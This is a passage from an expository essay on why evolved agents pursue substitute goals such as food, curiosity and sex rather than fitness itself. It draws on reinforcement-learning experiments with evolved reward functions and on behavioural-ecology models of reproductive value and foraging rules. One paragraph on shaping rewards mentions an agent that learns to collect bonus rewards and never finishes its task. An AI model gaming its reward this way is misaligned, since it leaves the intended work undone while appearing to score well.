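The Boxes experiment is closer to the situation of a young animal that cannot yet breed. It uses the same grid, with two boxes in its corners. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat the food inside before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. If eating is the only reward, the agent has no way to tell which actions are useful during that first half.

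Of 54,000 reward functions, the best one for this version rewarded eating but also made hunger slightly less unpleasant at the moment a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of life opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, they already knew how to open the boxes and began eating at close to their full rate. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point, and they tended to stay by one box, while the others ran back and forth and ate from both. The balance was again delicate, because some reward functions led agents to keep the boxes open even more of the time but neglect to eat.

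### A wrong model of the world

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes an agent that lives for 10,000 steps in a maze of three short dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It builds a model of what each action leads to, instead of using Q-learning, and at every step it works out the best plan according to that model.

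The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a bonus for doing something the agent had not done recently in the same place. The averages below are over 200 lives.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

An agent rewarded only for what counted as fitness did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model based its predictions only on current observations, so it could not take into account that the agent had just eaten the worm. After finding food at the end of a corridor, the agent kept expecting food there. The model also predicted that any action the agent had not yet tried would change nothing, so the agent had no reason to look elsewhere. It typically ate one worm and got stuck. The agent with the novelty bonus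 had the same faulty expectations, but the bonus was large enough to make it explore the other corridors anyway.

The experiment shows that a learner with a poor understanding of its world can do better at a task if its goal is something other than success at the task. The figure of 1.1 supports little beyond that. The agent received its reward as soon as it ate, so long delays played no part in the result, and worms were not scarce.

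Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested whether a better understanding would remove the advantage of a well-chosen reward in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. In a similar maze, they used an agent that kept track of where it had looked since its last meal. It ate 0.115 worms per step, while an agent without this memory ate 0.075 even with the best reward.

In another test, they let the agent see the worm from anywhere but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm was never more than eight steps away. For each planning depth from zero to nine, they searched for the best combination of the eating reward and the novelty bonus. With no planning, the agent moved at random, so the reward made no difference. At intermediate depths the bonus helped a lot, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. From eight steps upwards, the agent could plan all the way to its next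 meal, and it did best when eating was its only reward.

This supports the chess comparison, but it also limits the case against fitness as a guide. Substitute goals help an agent that can plan, but not far enough ahead. A chimpanzee that plans a few hours ahead and gives birth every few years is certainly such an agent. Sorg and colleagues suspect that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a substitute, and the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about an agent that fully understands its world.

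The best substitute depends on which limitation it has to make up for. In a third maze, the shortest route to the food led through a dark room where the agent could not tell two squares apart. When eating was its only reward, the agent kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes emerge on the other. It ate 0.014 worms per step. With the best reward function, which penalised it for being where its predictions had been failing, the agent took the long way round and ate 0.090 worms per step, almost the maximum possible.

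### Why a temporary hint is not enough

A programmer can help a slow learner without changing its goal by adding extra rewards, known as shaping rewards. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to do this that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The programmer gives each situation a score, and whenever the agent moves it receives the change in score, with a small adjustment for the discounting of later rewards. If scores are higher nearer food, walking towards the food earns a bonus and walking away loses the same amount, so the agent cannot profit by pacing up and down. Without such a safeguard, an agent may learn to collect the extra rewards and never finish the task. Singh and colleagues cite a well-known attempt to teach a program to ride a bicycle as an example of this failure.

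If shaping were enough, selection could have given animals fitness as their goal, plus some early hints. Singh and colleagues give two reasons why this would not have been enough in their experiments. First, the hints fade. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that adding shaping rewards is equivalent to starting the agent with different estimates in its table, and experience gradually overwrites those. In Boxes, a hint that opening boxes is worthwhile would have to last through 10,000 steps of contrary evidence. Animal curiosity doesn't seem to fade in this way. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before they eat, and the chance to explore keeps working as a reward even when it never leads to food.

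Their other reason applies however long the agent lives. Shaping does not change which behaviour is best under the original reward, but this doesn't help an agent that cannot find that behaviour. In the maze with the hidden worms, the best plan the agent could make from its faulty model was to keep returning to an empty corridor. It needed a reward that would permanently change what it did.

Starting estimates can still make a large difference. In Hungry-Thirsty, an agent that received a reward of one for eating and zero for everything else did very badly. It did much better when it also received a small penalty for each hungry step. The agent's estimates start near zero, so if every hungry step is penalized, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it tries those instead. This second reward function is still based only on eating, and it is the fairer baseline.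 The substitutes that Singh and colleagues found did better than this baseline too.

### Food in place of births

In all these experiments, fitness was the amount of food eaten. Singh and colleagues remark that they could just as well have called each meal a procreation event, but an agent with 400 offspring in a lifetime would get feedback on its reproduction far more often than a chimpanzee does. The comparison therefore favoured fitness as a reward. The agents received fitness feedback hundreds of times, often within a few steps of the action responsible, and the substitute rewards still did better. Fitness would presumably have done worse with only a handful of births per life, although nobody tested that here.

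The researchers also introduced a bias in the other direction, which is harder to dismiss, by choosing what the reward functions could refer to. Sorg and colleagues included the novelty bonus because they expected it to help, and the search only had to find the right weight for it. In evolution, an equivalent of the bonus has to arise by mutation, and selection can act only on the variants that exist. The experiments therefore show that good substitutes exist for these agents, but not that selection would produce them.

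*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates evolution without a fitness score, which brings it closer to natural selection. Its agents move on a plane, gain energy by eating, and lose it by moving and by staying alive. Older agents and those with less energy are more likely to die, and those with more energy are more likely to have a child. A child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, but none of what the parent learned. The simulation began with 50 agents that were almost indifferent to everything and ran for 300 to 400 generations.

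A strong liking for food evolved in all five runs of the basic version, but the reward for movement varied. In three runs, agents evolved a slight dislike of movement, which saves energy. In the other two, they evolved a strong liking for it, which wastes energy but may get a newborn moving before it has tasted food. When Kanagawa and Doya added a poisonous food that drained energy, agents in most runs evolved to like it, though less than they liked proper food. When food was very plentiful, the rewards hardly evolved.

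So selection did produce a substitute for reproduction without anyone specifying it, but the substitute was reliable only for the signal that mattered most. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, an exhaustive search could find the right penalty for thirst to two decimal places. A taste for poison also evolved in the simulation, and it seems to have persisted because the agents that had it ate enough good food to survive.

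The most recent work has moved away from reproduction. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, evolve reward functions that a language model writes as short programs, with no task set in advance. A reward function survives if the agent trained on it earns more of that reward than any other agent in the population, and more than random behaviour would. In a card-handling world, the researchers kept the resulting skills fixed and trained a controller to switch between them on ten new tasks. With 10,000 rounds of practice, the controller did better than agents that had practised each task from scratch for 20,000. This resembles the play in Boxes, where agents learned something useful before it could gain them any food. But Bolouri and colleagues did not include an agent with fitness as its reward, and a language model that plans which rewards to try next is very different from blind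 mutation.

### Making the reward match fitness

Abrantes and colleagues instead made the reward as close to fitness as they could. At every step, each agent receives a reward for every living agent, equal to the share of genes the two have in common. An agent therefore gains by staying alive, having offspring and helping relatives. When it dies, it receives a final reward for all the copies of its genes that will exist in the future, with later copies counting for less. The program estimates this final reward from the prospects of the surviving relatives.

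Abrantes and colleagues simulated a world where agents gather food, fight and reproduce without sex. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Then they learned to reproduce, and violence within families increased as the families grew. Later they learned to recognise and spare their kin. In the last stage, old agents past breeding age let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stores of food. When the researchers prevented attacks within a family at this stage, the family became smaller. In direct competition, these agents also drove agents produced by a standard evolutionary search to extinction.

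These agents succeeded with a reward very close to fitness, so some learners can use such a reward. But no animal learns under the conditions they had. At every step, each agent's reward reflected how its genes were doing across the whole population, which Abrantes and colleagues say is possible only in a simulation. They trained the agents in 400 copies of the world at once. What the program learned also carried over from one generation to the next, whereas an animal's experience is lost when it dies, so the learner in this experiment was more like a lineage than an individual.

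Even so, the reward was slow to reflect poor foraging, because a family that gathers food badly takes a while to starve. To speed up the training, Abrantes and colleagues replaced the reward in some runs with the amount of food that an agent and its relatives had just collected, again weighted by shared genes. They call this the "sugary" reward, and it gives early feedback somewhat as a sweet tooth does in an animal. They consider the original reward more correct and used it for the comparison with evolutionary search. With the original reward, their larger networks went through the same four stages but took longer and had more setbacks.

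Fitness works better as a reward when actions affect it immediately. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, had 64 agents play one-step games in which each player could give up *c* of its own payoff to add *b* to the other's. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus the other player's, weighted by their genetic similarity. The agents learned to help those whose similarity was greater than *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Each choice had one immediate effect, and the agents could make the same choice many times. Rosseau and colleagues intend to try similar rewards in a larger world where agents forage, fight and reproduce over long periods. They expect to face the credit-assignment problem there, because a reward will no longer have one clear cause.

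## Reproductive value as a measure for single decisions

An animal that had to learn from births would struggle to tell which of its earlier decisions had led to them. But an animal that already knew its odds of starvation, predation and breeding could calculate how many offspring to expect from each option and choose the option with the most, without waiting for any births. So the delay between a decision and a birth does not by itself rule out fitness as a guide to single decisions. Biologists do this calculation for model animals whose odds they have set, and they call the result reproductive value.

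### From Fisher to a common currency

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher introduced reproductive value in 1930 to compare individuals of different ages. He asked how much a person of a given age will contribute, on average, to the ancestry of future generations. A girl of fifteen has a higher value than a newborn because the newborn may die before she is fifteen.

Reproductive value depends on more than age. Avery (2014), in *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision*, applies Fisher's idea to a nematode worm. A worm about to lay 20 eggs is worth at least 20 times as much as a single egg in the same place. A larva close to starvation is worth less than a well-fed one of the same age, but its value jumps when it smells food nearby, even though the food was there all along. This is because Avery means value given what the worm can sense, since its decisions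 can't depend on anything else.

In 1986 John McNamara and Alasdair Houston proposed reproductive value as a common currency for decisions, and Marc Mangel and Colin Clark made a similar proposal in the same year. They needed a way to compare unlike things. A vole that leaves cover may gain some energy from a seed and may lose its life to a hawk, and no number of joules obviously equals a 1 per cent chance of death. But both affect the number of offspring the vole can expect, so offspring can serve as the unit for both. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, define the reproductive value of an animal in state *x* at time *t* as

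*V*(*x*, *t*) = E[number of surviving offspring produced from time *t* onwards, given state *x* at time *t*]

The state can include anything that affects the animal's prospects, such as its energy reserves, the quality of its mate or the number of young in its nest. This version counts every surviving offspring equally. In more general versions, how much an offspring counts depends on its condition at the start of life and on when it is born, because earlier offspring can reproduce sooner.

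### Working backwards

Suppose the animal has to choose an action *u* for the interval between *t* and *t* + 1. The number of offspring it can then expect is

*H*(*x*, *t*; *u*) = *B*(*x*, *t*; *u*) + E[*V*(*X*, *t* + 1)]

*B* is the expected number of offspring that it produces during the interval and that survive to the end of it. *X* is the animal's own state at the end, which depends partly on the action and partly on luck, so E averages over the possibilities. A dead animal has a value of zero. The best action is the one with the highest *H*, and an animal that takes it has the reproductive value

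*V*(*x*, *t*) = max over *u* of *H*(*x*, *t*; *u*)

Solving these equations for time *t* requires the values for *t* + 1, so the calculation starts at the end and works back one interval at a time, a method called state-dependent dynamic programming.

Suppose an animal has one decision left before the breeding season. If it ends the winter with 1, 2 or 3 units of reserves, its reproductive value will be 1, 2 or 2.2 respectively. Foraging adds one unit but carries a 20 per cent risk of death, and resting changes nothing. The animal produces no offspring in the meantime, so *B* is zero.

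| Reserves | Value of resting | Value of foraging | Better choice | Largest death risk worth taking for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | Forage | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76 | Rest | about 9% |

The last column gives the risk *z* at which the two options are equally good. At that risk, (1 − *z*) × *V*(*x* + 1) = *V*(*x*), so *z* = 1 − *V*(*x*)/*V*(*x* + 1). This is 1 − 1/2 for the animal with 1 unit and 1 − 2/2.2 for the animal with 2 units. The food and the danger are the same for both, but the first animal's threshold is higher because a second unit doubles reproductive value, while a third raises it by only a tenth.

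If the animal with 1 unit has an extra decision before this one, resting still leaves it with 1 unit, but that is now worth 1.6 because it can forage next time. If it forages and survives, it will have 2 units, worth 2. It therefore breaks even at a risk of 1 − 1.6/2, or 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the same meal at the last opportunity. This is why, as McNamara and colleagues point out, one cannot specify the best action now without also specifying what the animal will do later.

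Their vole has a slightly harder problem, because it uses up one unit of energy in each interval whatever it does. If a food item contains *e* units and a hawk kills a vole in the open with probability *z*, the vole should leave cover when

*V*(*x* + *e* − 1, *t* + 1) − *V*(*x* − 1, *t* + 1) > *z* × *V*(*x* + *e* − 1, *t* + 1)

The left side is the value of the food, measured in future offspring. The right side is the chance of death multiplied by the offspring the vole would lose by dying. Each extra unit of reserves usually adds less value than the one before, and in that case the vole should go out only if its reserves are below a critical level. This level falls as the danger outside increases.

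As an approximation, suppose a small bird at dusk needs a fixed amount of energy to survive the night and gains nothing from having more. If it still needs one more meal, it should accept any risk less than certain death to get it, but if it already has enough energy, it should accept no risk to get more food.

A criterion that covers a whole life can therefore give an exact value to a choice about the next few minutes. In the worked example, the numbers 1, 2 and 2.2 stand for all the breeding the animal can expect from the spring onwards. Calculating them means working back through the following years as well.

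### What the calculation demands

To make this calculation, an animal would need to know the probability of every result of every action in every state, and work out its own best behaviour even in situations it might never reach. Even modest models become large. In *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain during dieting attempts* (Higginson and McNamara, 2016), a model animal decides how much to forage from only three pieces of information: its reserves (up to 100 units), whether food is currently plentiful or scarce, and its estimate of the probability that it lives in a good world. In the good world, plentiful spells last 50 periods on average and scarce ones last 10. In the bad world, both last 20 on average.

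If one rounds the estimate to the nearest percentage point, these three pieces of information can combine in about 20,000 ways, and one has to calculate the best amount of foraging for each. Ten pieces of information with ten levels each would give ten billion combinations. Frankenhuis and colleagues (2019) think conventional dynamic programming is infeasible for highly complex environments, even for a biologist with a computer.

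An animal's estimate of its conditions can affect how much risk it accepts. In one simulation by Higginson and McNamara, food alternated between plentiful and scarce every 32 periods, and the animal became convinced that food was scarce. When its reserves were low, it would then accept up to about twice the risk of death for two food items as it would have under constant plenty. Higginson and McNamara assume only that selection has produced animals that behave as though they calculate probabilities, not that real animals do the calculations.

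Knowing the average outcome of each option is not always enough either. At its first moult, Avery's worm must take either the ordinary path, which commits it to becoming an adult, or a slower one on which it can still turn into a dauer, a spore-like larva that can survive for months without food. The growing larva has about a 4 per cent chance of dying each hour, so it has a 68 per cent chance of reaching its next moult on the ordinary path, which takes 9 hours, and a 51 per cent chance on the slower one, which can take 16.

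Suppose a dauer has a reproductive value of 1. If the worm is certain that continuing to adulthood will also be worth 1 at the next moult, the ordinary path is worth 0.68 now and the slower one 0.51. If continuing will instead be worth either 2 or 0, with equal probability, the average is still 1 and the ordinary path is still worth 0.68. But a worm on the slower path can become a dauer if conditions turn out badly, so its average value is 1.5 at the moult and 0.76 now, which makes the slower path the better choice. Avery estimates that the ability to take uncertainty into account may raise a worm's reproductive value by as much as 5 per cent, which is plenty for selection to act on.

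Few biologists believe that worms or voles do these calculations. McNamara and colleagues expect animals to follow simple rules of thumb that come close to maximising fitness in natural conditions. A vole that fears hawks and gets hungrier as its reserves run down will behave nearly as if it had done the calculation, provided its hunger overcomes its fear at roughly the critical level of reserves. Voles whose hunger overcame their fear much too early or too late would have left fewer offspring.

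An animal can use different rules of this kind for different foods. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues) describes the noisy miner, an Australian bird that searches for insects by rules of movement but relies on its memory of places when looking for nectar. Remembering places is more useful for finding nectar because flowers stay where they are and soon run dry, while insects are hidden and move about.

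A simpler rule loses some accuracy. Rands (2011), in *Approximating Optimal Behavioural Strategies Down to Rules-of-Thumb*, compared the exact solution to a foraging problem for a pair of animals with a simulation in which each animal followed a much simpler rule based on that solution. The simulated pairs still behaved in complicated ways, and the results of the two methods matched on some points but not on others.

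*Irrational choice and the value of information* defends models based on this calculation as accounts of what evolved mechanisms achieve. The mechanisms need not perform the calculation themselves, so its difficulty alone is not an objection to the models.

### Food per minute

Reproductive value is hard for an animal to calculate and almost as hard for a field biologist to measure. Much foraging research therefore uses a short-term measure instead, usually the rate at which an animal takes in energy. The idea is that an animal that feeds quickly will have more energy and time for everything else that affects its reproduction.

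Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, illustrate this with a woodpecker deciding when to leave one tree for the next. If the flight between trees takes τ minutes on average and the bird gets *g*(*t*) insects by staying *t* minutes, its intake rate is *g*(*t*)/(τ + *t*). Insects become harder to find as the bird eats them, so it might get 5 in the first minute, 3 in the second, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth. With a one-minute flight, it does best to leave after two minutes, which gives 8 insects every 3 minutes. With a four-minute flight, it does best to stay for three minutes, which gives 10 insects every 7 minutes.

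Many species do stay longer in a patch of food when the next one is further away. In a field experiment published in 1984, Alex Kacelnik trained parent starlings to collect mealworms for their young from a dispenser, and varied its distance from the nest. The model accurately predicted how the average load changed with travel time.

Such results do not show which rate the animal is maximising. The gross rate is the energy gained per unit of time, and the net rate subtracts the energy spent. Efficiency is the energy gained divided by the energy spent. Suppose a starling can get 10 units of energy by walking for 10 seconds, using 1 unit, or by flying for 5 seconds, using 4. Flying has the higher gross rate (2 units per second against 1) and the higher net rate (1.2 against 0.9), but walking is more efficient (10 against 2.5). If flying used 6 units, its net rate would fall to 0.8, and only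 its gross rate would still be higher than walking's.

In *To walk or to fly?* (2001), Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik gave starlings a choice of this kind. They tested 11 different amounts of flying for one food reward, and for each they adjusted the amount of walking needed for the same reward until the birds showed no preference. The three currencies predict different points of indifference, and the birds' choices fitted the net rate best.

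That supports net rate as a description of what the birds choose, but it doesn't show that a higher net rate leads to more offspring. To test that, Lemon altered the net rate of energy gain in four breeding populations of randomly chosen birds in *The Energetics of Lifetime Reproductive Success in the Zebra Finch Taeniopygia-guttata* (1993), and tracked how often they produced broods, how many young they could support and how well the parents survived. Two years earlier, Lemon had found that zebra finches had lower fitness when their seed contained more chaff, which makes each seed take longer to find.

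A period of slow feeding can delay breeding even after it ends. In another experiment, 24 pairs of zebra finches spent six weeks on seed mixed with no chaff, an equal weight of chaff or three times as much, with more chaff making feeding slower. They then got clean seed and a nest box. Pairs that had been given more chaff took longer to lay their first egg, although the effect depended on whether they had also regrown plucked tail feathers.

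Energy intake is therefore a reasonable proxy for reproduction in these birds, but unlike reproductive value, it gives a unit of food the same value for every animal. In the worked example, an extra unit was worth 1 to the animal with low reserves and 0.2 to the other. The rate of intake also leaves out the danger from hawks. It is most useful for comparing options that are about equally dangerous, for an animal that can use all the food it gets.

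### Short-sighted rules

Animals often fail to maximise even their food intake. In a standard laboratory test, a pigeon or a rat chooses between a small reward after a short delay and a larger one after a longer delay, then waits a fixed interval before the next choice. Animals commonly take the small reward even when waiting for the larger one would bring them more food per hour, and the length of the interval barely affects their choice. *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, a review of theories of how animals choose between rewards at different times, cites many experiments in which every trial took the same total time, so choosing the small reward saved no time. The animals still did not always choose the larger one.

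One explanation is that rewards in nature may disappear while an animal waits, because a rival takes the food or a predator turns up. *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies* (Burk and Averbeck, 2023) uses computer models to explore when this uncertainty makes impatience advantageous. But interruptions may be too rare to explain the impatience animals show. If they happen at a constant rate λ, a reward of *A* pellets after *d* seconds is worth *A*e^(−λ*d*). Preferring two pellets after 5 seconds to four after 20 then makes sense only if e^(15λ) is greater than 2, which means an interruption more often than about once every 22 seconds. Stevens and Stephens think the rates needed are probably much higher than those in nature. They also cite experiments with birds and humans in which adding interruptions did not increase the preference for the quicker reward.

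David Stephens and Dack Anderson suggested in 2001 that the animals follow a short-sighted rule that works well for the choices they usually face. A woodpecker in a tree does not choose between two sealed packages. It has already taken some food and must decide whether to stay for more. Suppose that travelling takes τ seconds, that the first *B*₁ items take another *t*₁ seconds, and that staying brings *B*₂ more items in *t*₂ seconds. Over many visits, staying gives the higher rate of intake if

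(*B*₁ + *B*₂)/(τ + *t*₁ + *t*₂) > *B*₁/(τ + *t*₁)

Multiplying out and cancelling the terms common to both sides leaves

*B*₂/*t*₂ > *B*₁/(τ + *t*₁)

This compares the next food the bird would get by staying with the next food it would get by leaving, each divided by the time until the bird gets it. A bird that considers only its next food will therefore make the choice with the best long-term result.

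The same rule can fail badly in the laboratory test. Suppose τ is 60 seconds, *t*₁ is 5 seconds and *t*₂ is 15 seconds, with two pellets each time. In a patch, the bird can get two pellets in 15 seconds by staying or two in 65 seconds by leaving, because the 60 seconds of travel come after the decision to leave. It rightly stays. In the laboratory, the 60 seconds are over before the bird chooses, so it leaves them out and compares two pellets in 5 seconds with four in 20 seconds. It chooses the two and ends up with about 111 pellets an hour when it could have had 180.

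Stephens and Anderson tested blue jays in both situations, with the same amounts of food and the same timing. In the laboratory version, a jay chose between two pellets soon and four pellets later. In the patch version, it hopped to a perch, received two pellets, and then either left to start again or waited for two more. They ran twelve treatments with different delays and intervals.

In the patch version, the jays generally chose whichever option, staying or leaving, gave the higher long-term rate. In the laboratory version, the difference in rates only weakly affected their choices, and under almost all conditions they took the smaller reward more often than in the patch version. Bourgeois-Gironde (2012), in *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules*, adds that with a 5-second delay to the first food, longer intervals made the jays more willing to wait in the patch version and less willing in the laboratory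 version. With a 50-second delay, the interval had no effect.

Stephens and McLinn returned to the question in *Choice and context* (2003). One of its two experiments tested whether a single rule could explain the jays' behaviour in both situations, and the results did not support this. But the jays did treat the travel time and the first delay as one combined wait, as the explanation requires. They became more willing to stay as the total wait grew, regardless of how the experimenters divided it. The algebra shows that a short-sighted rule can give good long-term results, and the jays chose well in the patch, but it is not clear that they also used this rule in the laboratory.

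A short-sighted rule may do better than a far-sighted one, because animals judge short times more accurately than long ones. Telling 3 seconds from 5 is easier than telling 11 from 13, which are the same times with an 8-second interval added to each. An animal that included the interval would sometimes get the comparison wrong.

*Reassessing intertemporal choice* found some evidence of a similar contrast in people, who chose better in a foraging task than in a test of self-control. Differences between species may also reflect the choices they face in the wild. Captive bonobos are less willing to wait for food than captive chimpanzees, and wild bonobos live where food is more abundant, so they lose less by moving on. But the two species differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show that this is the reason.

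### The behavioural gambit

Behavioural ecologists have long relied on the phenotypic gambit, the assumption that the details of inheritance do not stop selection from reaching the best available trait. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013), in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, argue that the usual models of behaviour also depend on a second assumption, that learning and an animal's other psychological mechanisms will produce the behaviour the model identifies as best for a given situation. But selection shapes a mechanism over all the situations in which animals use it, and the mechanism may do poorly in some of them.

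Probability matching seems to be a poor way to choose. If option A gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and option B 30 per cent, most animals choose A about 70 per cent of the time. They get a reward on 58 per cent of their choices (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but would get one on 70 per cent if they always chose A. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* (2024) mentions the possibility that matching is a by-product of a learning process that selection has tuned to work well overall.

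Other animals can add to the problem. According to an early argument, evolved learning rules must arrive at the evolutionarily stable behaviour, which no alternative can displace once every animal has adopted it. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (2024) objects that this argument treated the other animals' behaviour as fixed, when they are learning too.

Some apparent mistakes may come from rules that work well in the wild. Birds, insects and fish tend to prefer a food source they learned about when hungry to one they learned about when well fed, even if the other source is just as profitable or more so. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues describe simulations in which this bias evolves because conditions change slowly between rich and poor and the animals cannot tell directly which they are in. Hunger is then a sign of poor conditions, when choosing the right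 food matters most. When an experimenter controls the animals' hunger, it no longer indicates poor conditions, but the animals still have the bias.

This kind of explanation is easy to abuse, since one can probably imagine an environment that would excuse any mistake. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues accept that a model which explains a bias does not rule out other explanations, and they ask for predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, they predict that some biases should be stronger in animals that depend on tightly clumped, short-lived food, such as fruit, than in grazers, whose food is stable and widespread. Testing this would require comparable measurements of the biases across many species and detailed records of how their food supply varies in the wild.

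## Why evolved preferences are for food and sex rather than descendants

People want food and sex for their own sake, even though they can work out how to have descendants. A vole cannot work this out, but it gets hungrier as its reserves run down, so it eats without needing to want descendants. For a creature that can reason, the simplest design might be a single desire for descendants, which would lead it to eat only to stay fertile and have sex only to conceive. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, argue that people are not like this because even someone who reasons well from what she can see lacks facts that affected her ancestors' reproduction for a very long time. A liking for food can make up for her ignorance of those facts.

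### The designer and the eyes

Rayo and Robson picture selection as a designer who chooses a person's desires and then leaves her to act on them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal is usually an employer, who can influence the agent only through pay, but the designer can choose what the agent wants. The designer is a metaphor for selection's long process of trial and error.

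The designer "knows" whatever stayed the same over many generations, for example that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The individual knows local conditions, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks. Rayo and Robson, borrowing a phrase from the economist Ken Binmore, call the individual nature's "eyes". The two have no conflict of interest, but the designer cannot pass its knowledge on to the individual.

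What the individual should want depends on whether she was born knowing the ancestral facts and whether her desires can change with everything she observes, which gives four cases.

| | Desires can vary with local conditions | Desires stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **She knows the ancestral facts** | A desire for fitness is enough | A desire for fitness is enough |
| **She does not** | A reward for the right action in each situation | Fitness plus a liking for certain actions |

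A person who knew everything the designer knew would need only the desire for fitness. She would still be unlucky at times, but no other desire would lead her to better choices. This case is the benchmark for the others, but Rayo and Robson reject it as a description of people, who are not born knowing, for instance, that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children's prospects. Mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good, so a liking for the smell can lead people to choose them without that knowledge.

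If desires could respond to every detail of the situation, a person would not need the knowledge or have to draw inferences. The designer could attach a reward of 1 to the best action in each situation and 0 to all the others. Some desires do vary a little with the situation. For example, a cold drink is pleasant to someone who is too hot. But a full list of such rewards would have to cover every situation she might meet. Rayo and Robson speculate that an animal able to infer what to do would be more efficient than one with such a list.

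The remaining case is a person who lacks the ancestral facts and whose desires stay the same whatever she sees. Suppose she is a forager deciding how much fat to put on before a lean season, and her fitness falls with the square of the difference between her reserves, *x*, and the right amount. Her ancestors' experience suggests 10 kilograms, but the signs she can see this year suggest 4. If the ancestral evidence is three times as precise, the best estimate is 8.5 kilograms, with three quarters of the weight on the ancestral evidence.

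If she wanted only descendants, she would put on 4 kilograms, because her own evidence is all she has. But suppose she also dislikes being far from 10 kilograms, so that her utility is

fitness − 3(*x* − 10)²

As far as she can tell, fitness falls with (*x* − 4)². Her desire to be fat adds 3(*x* − 10)², and she chooses the *x* that minimizes the sum, which is 8.5 kilograms. If the signs had pointed to 12 kilograms instead of 4, the same desire would have led her to choose 10.5. Each is the best choice given both kinds of evidence, and she can make it without knowing why she wants to be fat.

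Rayo and Robson prove that this works more generally. Under certain conditions, mainly that a more favourable state of the world makes it worthwhile to do more of every action, a utility function consisting of fitness plus a term for the action itself leads to the best choice whatever the individual observes, which fitness alone almost never does. The added term should be strong where the ancestral evidence is good compared with what an individual can find out, and it disappears when her own evidence is perfect.

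They illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous in total because there are so many to cross. People seldom have a good reason to approach a large carnivore, so a fixed fear of one rarely keeps them from doing anything useful. They often have a good reason to cross a river, so it makes sense for them to judge each crossing on the spot. This is only an anecdote, and the theorem does not establish that human fears follow this pattern.

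### A liking that corrects a mistake

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, had already reached a similar conclusion by considering a simpler choice. An animal accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat, and then succeeds or fails. Success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. The probability of success is *p* if the animal accepts and *q* if it rejects. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, and the animal sees only imperfect signs of them.

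Success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, and the act of accepting adds a utility *L* regardless of the outcome. The true gain from accepting is *D* = *p* − *q*, and the animal's estimate of that gain is *d*. The animal accepts when *d* + *L* > 0, but it would do best to accept when *D* > 0.

Suppose an organism always underestimates the gain from eating by 0.1. If eating would raise its chance of success from 0.70 to 0.75, it expects a fall to 0.65 and doesn't eat. If it also has a liking for eating worth 0.1, it eats when (*D* − 0.1) + 0.1 > 0, where *D* is the true change in its chance of success from eating. This simplifies to *D* > 0, so the organism now eats whenever eating would raise its chances and still refuses food when eating would lower them.

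Mistakes are rarely so regular. In general, the best liking satisfies

E[*D* | *d* = −*L*] = 0

The animal should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average, given the signs it has. It can do without a liking, and have utility for outcomes alone, only if the true gain averages zero when it judges the gain to be zero. An animal that processes information perfectly always meets this condition, but any other animal meets it only by coincidence, when its mistakes in one direction happen to balance those in the other.

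An animal may need a liking for food even if it usually overrates food. Suppose that when the animal estimates a gain of *d*, the true gain averages 0.1 + 0.5*d*. An estimate of 0.4 is then too optimistic, because the true gain averages 0.3. But a liking can change only close decisions, where the estimate is near zero, and there the animal is too pessimistic. When it estimates zero, the true gain averages 0.1. The average true gain reaches zero only when the estimate is −0.2, so the best liking adds 0.2 to the estimate.

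If the animal's estimates were even less reliable, so that the true gain averaged 0.1 + 0.1*d*, the best liking would be 1, enough to override almost any estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people cannot choose to go without blinking for more than a few seconds, since a person is unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

How much an animal likes an action therefore depends on what the animal fails to understand as well as on how much the action adds to its fitness. Courtship need not be enjoyable to an animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Sex is different because its chance of producing offspring is hard for an animal to know. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a successful birth, and this chance varies with the partners' age and health.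 Mutations can easily make a sexual urge stronger or weaker, but it would take far more to produce an animal that knew these probabilities.

### Could selection improve beliefs instead?

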